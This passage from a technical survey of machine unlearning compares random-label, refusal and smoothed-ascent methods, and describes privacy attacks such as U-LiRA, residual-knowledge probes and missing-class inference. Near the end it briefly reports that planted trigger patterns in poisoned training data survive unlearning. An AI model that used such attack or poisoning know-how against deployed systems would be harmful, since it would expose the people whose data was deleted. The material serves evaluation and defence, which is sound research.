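| Random refusals with answer preservation | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Training toward equal probabilities beat NegGrad+ on all three measures, so that target doesn't necessarily ruin a language model. Much of the damage in the random-token studies probably came from the lack of a retain set. The gentler loss may also have helped the equal-probability method.

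The refusals were drawn at random from 100 phrases such as "I don't know". Training on them kept the model's output grammatical, but the model began refusing questions about people it should still know. Ordinary training on the retain set didn't prevent this. Yuan and colleagues fixed it by adding a loss that raises the probability of the true answer relative to a refusal for each retained question.

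### Smoothed Gradient Ascent

Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) returned to the idea of combining ascent with other answers in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*. Their method, Smoothed Gradient Ascent, applies the smoothing formula used for classifiers to whole texts. For each text to forget, an engineer collects K − 1 "normal" texts. These are similar retained examples, harmless texts written by GPT-4o-mini, or refusals. With a smoothing rate r, the weights are

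−(1 − (K − 1)r/K) for the text to forget, and −r/K for each normal text.

The model is trained by gradient ascent on texts with negative weights and in the ordinary way on texts with positive weights. At r = 0, the method is plain gradient ascent. With K = 5 and r = −2, the text to forget has a weight of −2.6 and each normal text has a weight of 0.4. If r is positive, the normal texts have negative weights, so by this formula the model would unlearn them too, which conflicts with the aim of reinforcing safe answers.

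The engineer chooses the normal texts to resemble the forgotten text, unlike the random answers of 2023. The gain over plain ascent varied with the model. TOFU is a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. Its forgetting score is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, so 1 is a perfect match. The best smoothing rate raised the score from 0.05 to 0.40 on OPT-2.7B and from 0.05 to 0.10 on Phi-1.5B. On Llama 2 the score stayed at 0.007, but replacing the retained examples with texts from GPT-4o-mini raised it to 0.27. The same replacement lowered the score on Phi-1.5B to 0.007.

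For the Harry Potter test, the paper takes its figures for plain gradient ascent and the three-part method of 2023 from an earlier study. The forgetting gap is the distance between the unlearned model and one that never trained on the book, so lower is better. Perplexity is measured on ordinary text.

| Method | OPT-2.7B: gap | OPT-2.7B: perplexity | Llama 2: gap | Llama 2: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
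| Original | 1.53 | 15.6 | 3.66 | 9.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.73 | 10⁷¹ | 0.46 | 47.3 |
| Three-part method | 2.46 | 15.8 | 0.20 | 9.1 |
| Smoothed ascent, r = −0.2 | 0 | 10⁷² | 0.08 | 28.9 |
| Smoothed ascent, r = −2 | 0.01 | 670,000 | 0.35 | 18.7 |

Smoothed ascent had the smallest gaps, but a model with a gap of zero and a perplexity of 10⁷² no longer works. Even at its best perplexity, OPT-2.7B was unusable after smoothed ascent. On Llama 2, the older method forgot nearly as well and barely changed performance on ordinary text. Its training also included a loss term for unrelated text, while smoothed ascent relied only on its normal texts.

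A third test used BBC news articles. Llama 2's score for knowledge of the articles it should keep was 55.2 before unlearning, 0 after plain ascent and 1.9 after smoothed ascent. Pang and colleagues count the 1.9 as a success because the benchmark requires only a score above zero, but the model had lost nearly all the knowledge it was meant to keep.

### Similar examples left in the data

Random answers remain a baseline in 2026. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) describes relabelling questions with random refusals alongside gradient ascent. In *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained models of between 1 and 3 billion parameters on randomly generated answers, both alone and with losses on data to keep. They compared this with gradient ascent and with NPO, a form of ascent whose updates adapt as the answer becomes less likely.

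The training data included 50 paraphrases of each question and answer to be forgotten. After unlearning only the original example, models could still answer the paraphrased questions with nearly every method, though less well than before. The exception appears to be random answers combined with a divergence penalty on retained data, which made models lose the basic ability to answer. The paraphrases also made the original example harder to forget.

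These results seem to contradict those of Yao and colleagues, whose models stopped giving harmful replies even to prompts they had not trained on. But Yao and colleagues trained for about 1,000 batches on many harmful examples, whereas Xu and colleagues unlearned single examples and left the paraphrases in the retain set. Xu and colleagues count the surviving knowledge as a failure, and by their measure retraining from scratch fails too. If a retrained model is the standard, a model that learned the same fact from 50 retained paraphrases should still know it.

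## Whether the data's influence is removed or only hidden

A model may rightly keep knowledge that it could have learned from other data. The problem is a model that gives wrong answers about the deleted data while still retaining traces of it.

Suppose two image classifiers, A and B, misclassify the same photograph of a truck. Only model B's original training data included the photograph, and an engineer later trained model B on it again with the label "frog". Forget accuracy counts one error for each model, so it doesn't distinguish them.

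The two models' probabilities might tell them apart. Model A could give 0.55 to "automobile" and 0.40 to "truck", because trucks look like cars. Model B could give 0.90 to "frog", an answer few models would give unless trained to. Testing slightly altered copies of the photograph might also reveal a difference. If model B has tied "frog" to small details of the original, it may still label an altered copy "truck". A third test is to train both models on the photograph with its true label. If model B learns the label much sooner than model A, it had probably retained something from its original training on the photograph.

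Models that never saw the photograph also differ from one another by chance, so no single sign is conclusive, and the comparison has to cover many models of each kind. If the two groups don't differ in any respect, the photograph's influence is gone, even though model B was trained on a wrong label for it. The formal guarantees for noise-based methods limit this difference between the groups, but random-label unlearning has no such guarantee.

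### How a wrong answer can reveal a deletion

A simple membership inference attack treats high confidence in the true label as a sign that the model trained on an image. Random labels lower that confidence, so the attack tends to classify forgotten images as unseen. But an attacker who knows that a company uses random labels can instead look for ordinary images on which the model is strangely unsure or confidently wrong.

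In the 2% skin-disease test by Laguna and colleagues, random labels reduced the share of pairs the attack ranked correctly to 36.6%, so an attacker who reversed the ranking would have been right in 63.4% of pairs. Graves and colleagues reported a recall of zero for relabelling, which may hide the same weakness.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, describe the test as a game. A researcher trains a model, makes it unlearn a forget set, and flips a coin to choose between a forgotten example and one the model never saw. The attacker, who knows the training and unlearning procedures, must say which kind of example was chosen. If unlearning is perfect, even the best attacker can only guess and will be right about half the time. But a weak attacker can also score near 50% when unlearning has failed.

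### U-LiRA

Most attacks in the unlearning literature apply one rule to every example. Hayes and colleagues show that an attack with a separate rule for each example is much stronger. The best-known attack of this kind is U-LiRA, the unlearning likelihood ratio attack.

1. The tester trains many models on different random parts of the data and makes each one unlearn some of its examples.
2. For each photograph, the tester collects the outputs of models that trained on it and then unlearned it, and of models that never trained on it.
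3. The tester estimates how the model's confidence in the true label varies within each group, usually by fitting a bell curve.
4. The tester compares how likely the target model's confidence is under the two curves.

For example, confidence on an ordinary photograph of a cat can be measured as log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives the true class. Models that never saw the photograph might average 3, or p = 0.95, because they classify cats well, while models that unlearned it might average 0, or p = 0.5. If both groups follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, an output of p = 0.5 is about 90 times as likely from a model that unlearned the photograph as from one that never saw it. If both groups instead average 0 on an odd photograph, the same output doesn't help distinguish them. An attack that uses a single confidence threshold would treat the two photographs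 alike.

Hayes and colleagues tested per-example attacks on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 and on PaLM 2, a language model from Google. Many methods that had seemed private produced models that the attack could easily distinguish from retrained ones. Unlearning protected some forgotten examples better than before but exposed others more. With SCRUB and another leading method, more than half of the retained examples, which nobody had asked to remove, leaked more information after unlearning than before. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that U-LiRA models only forgotten and unseen examples, and proposes an attack that sorts examples into forgotten, unseen and retained.

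Part of the difficulty is that models unlearn different examples at different rates, but the engineer stops the run for all of them at once. Hayes and colleagues tried a simple way of choosing a separate stopping point for each example, but it did not improve privacy. The order of the training batches also affected which examples remained exposed.

This problem should also apply to random labels. They push almost equally on every well-memorised image, but the probability the model should end up giving the correct label differs between images. A retrained model may still give "cat" a probability of 0.95 for an ordinary cat and only 0.15 for an odd one, so enough training to bring the odd cat down to 0.15 would push the ordinary one too low. Matching the retrained model's average accuracy doesn't solve this. In the CIFAR-100 experiment by Cadet and colleagues, random labels and retraining both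 gave a forget accuracy of 55%. Two models with that score could be right on exactly the same images, or they could differ on as many as 90% of the images in the forget set.

That benchmark provides no direct evidence from U-LiRA on random labels. Cadet and colleagues ran the attack only on CIFAR-10, and only for the methods that had done best in less computationally demanding tests. They trained 64 models and made each unlearn ten different forget sets, for 640 unlearned models, after 6,400 trial runs to tune each method. They conclude that Convolution Transpose and Masked-Small-Gradients resist the attack. Masked-Small-Gradients uses gradients from the forget and retain sets to choose which weights to reset, then trains on the retain set. Neither method uses wrong labels, and Cadet and colleagues draw no conclusion about random labels or SalUn. The closest test of random labels is the attack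 by Laguna and colleagues, which also relied on many additional models.

### Residual knowledge in altered copies

*The Unseen Threat*, published in January 2026, looks for traces of forgotten images in slightly altered copies of them. For a forget-set image x with true label y, it defines residual knowledge as

r = Pr[unlearned model gives x′ the label y] / Pr[retrained model gives x′ the label y],

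where x′ is a random copy of x with a small change of size at most τ. A value above 1 means that the unlearned model recognises the altered copies more often than the retrained model does.

The experiments removed half of one class, so the models still trained on other examples of it. One experiment used all of CIFAR-10 and removed 2,000 images. Another used a small set of 200 training images from each of five CIFAR-10 classes and removed 100. A third used 100 ImageNet classes. For each forget-set image, the researchers made 100 noisy copies and counted how many each model classified correctly.

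The following table gives the share of forget-set images with a value above 1. Noisy gradient descent trains on the retain set with Gaussian noise added to each update. The NTK method corrects the weights once, using a linear approximation of the network. A noise level of 0.031 is about 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an image.

| Noise level | CIFAR-10, noisy gradient descent | Small set, NTK |
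|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.006 | 5.3% | 5% |
| 0.013 | 8.5% | 11% |
| 0.019 | 9.3% | 26% |
| 0.031 | 7.0% | 48% |

Both methods come from work on formal guarantees, so crude baselines are not the only methods that leave traces. But the CIFAR-10 figures probably overstate how much is hidden around the forgotten images. In the paper's figures for unaltered images, the retrained model misclassified 10.2% of the forget set, the unlearned model misclassified 13.6%, and their answers differed on 18.4%. For these figures to be consistent, the unlearned model must have been right and the retrained model wrong on roughly 5% to 7.5% of the images before anyone added noise. The table's first row omits these images, perhaps because including them would mean dividing by zero to calculate the ratio.

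The paper also doesn't control for chance. It compares the retrained model with itself, so that model's value is exactly 1 at every noise level. A second model, retrained from a different random start, would surely also score above 1 on some images, and the share of such images would show how much of the 8.5% is ordinary variation between training runs.

The average moved the other way in the CIFAR-10 test. At the highest noise level, the unlearned model misclassified 91% of the altered copies, compared with 27% for the retrained model. So the unlearned model recognised a few images too well and most far too poorly. *The Unseen Threat* treats values below 1 as more tolerable because the model can no longer recognise the images. But a large gap in either direction is a clue that someone asked for deletion, which that person may want to conceal.

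None of the 11 existing methods in the study was random-label unlearning. According to a footnote, gradient ascent can be seen as learning on randomised labels, but this holds only for the average direction of the updates. The gradient ascent model had residual knowledge below 1 even without noise, a sign of over-forgetting. Random labels might give the same result, or fixed wrong labels might leave the traces imagined for model B. In the small network that Tang and Khanna analysed, training can attach a wrong label to an image's incidental details while leaving the knowledge of its class mostly intact. Noise that disturbs those details could make the model predict the true label again, but none of these studies tested this.

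The study also measured how quickly each model relearned the forget set, by counting the epochs of further training needed to bring its loss on that set back to within 5% of the original model's. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model took about 17 epochs, while models unlearned with gradient ascent or NegGrad+ took one epoch. Before this further training, the gradient ascent model misclassified 61% of the forget set, compared with 9% for the retrained model, so by accuracy alone it had forgotten far too much. One likely reason it relearned so quickly is that gradient ascent ran for only one epoch at a very low learning rate, so the weights had barely changed. A little further training can therefore reverse a large fall in accuracy, and relearning time would be a useful test for random-label unlearning as well.

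A method can reduce residual knowledge by training on altered copies too. The paper's own method, RURK, adds gradient ascent on noisy copies of the forget set to the usual retain loss. On CIFAR-10, it had the smallest average gap from retraining, at 2.65 points compared with 2.71 for NegGrad+, but it did not relearn the forget set within 30 epochs. The theory also predicts that suppressing recognition over a wider neighbourhood can make the unlearned model easier to tell from a retrained one.

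### Inferring which class is missing

A different kind of leak reveals what was deleted. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (April 2026), Zheng, Chen and colleagues tested whether an attacker who has only the unlearned model can work out which class an engineer removed. If each class is a customer of a face-recognition service, a successful attack would identify the customer who left.

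An attacker can try to identify the forgotten class in two ways. In the first, the attacker has the model's weights and a little training data, retrains only the last layers of copies of the model on small sets of images, and compares those layers with the unlearned model's own. In the second, the attacker has no training data and constructs an artificial input for each class, optimised so that the model recognises it as strongly as possible. If the model is still unsure about that input, its class is probably the forgotten one. The second attack works with the weights or, less effectively, with only the model's output probabilities.

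The tests covered CIFAR-10, MNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN, with one or three of the ten classes removed. The unlearning methods were retraining, retain-only fine-tuning, random labels, subtraction of stored updates, and gradient ascent. Random labels reduced accuracy on the removed classes to zero on all four datasets. The next table shows attack success, which is the share of classes that the attacker correctly marked as removed or kept, averaged over the datasets. It includes one version of each type of attack.

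| Attack | One class: random labels | One class: retrained | Three classes: random labels | Three classes: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing last layers | 92.5% | 93.8% | 96.6% | 95.6% |
| Artificial inputs, using the weights | 100% | 99.8% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| Artificial inputs, using only outputs | 77.4% | 78.5% | 77.6% | 77.1% |
| Marking every class as kept | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |

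The last row follows from how success is counted and doesn't come from the paper. When one class in ten has been removed, an attacker who always answers that no class is missing is correct for nine of the ten classes. Zheng and colleagues use 50% as the level of random guessing, which makes their results look stronger than they are. With one class removed, the attack that used only outputs did worse than always answering that no class is missing. The attack that used artificial inputs and had access to the weights clearly works, identifying the missing class almost every time.

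Retrained models leaked about as much as models unlearned with random labels. A retrained model carries no influence from the deleted class, so the leak comes from the class's absence rather than from a trace of its images. The results therefore don't show that random labels fail to remove data, but they do show that even perfect removal may not keep a deletion secret. Some caution is needed because the supposedly retrained MNIST model still classified 28% of the removed digit's images correctly. This remains unexplained, since a model that never saw a class should almost never predict it.

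### Forget sets chosen to be difficult

The most direct evidence that random labels can hide data instead of removing it comes from *Challenging Forgets* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Most tests use a randomly chosen forget set, but Fan and colleagues searched for the set on which unlearning has the least effect. Their algorithm alternates between unlearning the current choice of images and changing that choice to minimize the unlearned model's loss on the chosen images.

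They applied this to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a tenth of the training images to forget, and ran each test ten times. "Judged unseen" again means that a membership attack classified an image as not part of the training data.

| Model or method | Random set: misclassified | Random set: judged unseen | Difficult set: misclassified | Difficult set: judged unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 5.3% | 12.9% | 0% | 0% |
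| Random labels | 3.6% | 28.0% | 1.9% | 96.7% |
| SalUn | 1.5% | 16.2% | 1.0% | 96.4% |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | 5.1% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

The retrained model classified every difficult image correctly, and the attack classified all of them as training images, although the model had never seen them. The unlearned model still classified 98% of them correctly after random-label unlearning, but the attack classified nearly all of them as unseen. The answers had hardly changed, so the attack must have detected another difference, most likely lower confidence.

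The correct value is zero, so Fan and colleagues say the 96.7%, which would look like excellent privacy on its own, gives a false sense of effectiveness. With random labels, the average gap from retraining over four measures rose from 4.4 points on random forget sets to 24.9 on difficult ones. With SalUn it rose from 1.9 to 24.5, and with retain-only fine-tuning it fell from 2.0 to 1.4. SalUn's mask had corrected most of the problem on random forget sets but barely helped on difficult ones.

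These figures also show how easily an observer could detect random-label unlearning. Suppose the observer has one of the difficult images and a model that is equally likely to have been retrained or unlearned with random labels. If the observer guessed "unlearned" whenever the attack judged the image unseen, and "retrained" otherwise, they would be right 98% of the time. With an image from a random forget set, they would be right only 58% of the time.

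The difficult images are common ones that resemble many others, not strange ones that the model has memorised. Removing them did not lower the retrained model's test accuracy, which was 94.7%, compared with 94.4% after removing a random tenth. In a test on celebrity faces, where the model had to recognise blond hair, much of the difficult set consisted of blond women, who are easy to learn because blond hair and being female often go together in that dataset. A model has little to forget about such images, so its predictions on them should barely change. But random labels produce as large a gradient on them as on any other confident prediction, so the gradient that makes the method fast also makes it change these predictions too much.

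A method that does very little has an advantage on this test. Fine-tuning only the last layers left the model nearly unchanged, and its average gap on the difficult set was 0.08 points. On random sets, its gap was about the same as with random labels, so a fair evaluation needs both kinds of forget set. Gradient ascent might disturb the difficult images less at first, because its gradients are tiny on confident predictions, but Fan and colleagues did not include it or NegGrad+, so their results can't confirm this.

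### Which standard fits which use

The case against random labels is weaker when the aim isn't privacy. Cadet and colleagues list removing erroneous data and bias among the reasons for unlearning, and Fan and colleagues add defence against security threats and preventing harmful output. The model's owner may then want the model to behave differently and have no reason to care whether an expert could detect the change.

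Repairing bad labels is the clearest example. If annotators have labelled wolves as dogs, the owner wants the model to classify new wolves correctly, and a remaining statistical trace of the old photographs harms nobody. An engineer who knows the correct label can train on it. Random labels are useful when the engineer knows only that the existing label is wrong, as in the tests by de Santana and Cordeiro. Test accuracy was the appropriate measure for those tests.

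Even when unlearning changes a model's behaviour on the forget set, the model still needs testing on other inputs. *The Unseen Threat* describes work by Pawelczyk and colleagues on poisoned training data, in which an attacker plants a pattern that makes the model misbehave whenever the pattern appears. Models still responded to the pattern after unlearning the poisoned examples. The paper also gives the example of a customer who leaves a payment system based on face or palm recognition. If the system rejects the customer's original image but accepts a slightly altered one, somebody could make unauthorised payments.

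| Purpose | Standard | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a person's scattered photographs | Outputs on each photograph resemble those of retrained models | An attack on each example that looks for confidence that is too low as well as too high |
| Ending a person's access to a recognition system | The system rejects that person | Original and altered images of the person |
| Repairing wrong labels | New images receive the right labels | Accuracy on correctly labelled test images |
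| Removing a planted pattern | The pattern no longer affects the answer | New images that contain the pattern |
| Concealing which class left | An outsider cannot identify the class | Attacks that search for a missing class, with retraining as a comparison |

One request can fall under two of these standards. A customer who leaves the payment system may want it to reject their face and also want nobody to learn that they were ever a customer. Greatly lowering the model's confidence in that customer helps with the first goal but can make the second harder to achieve.
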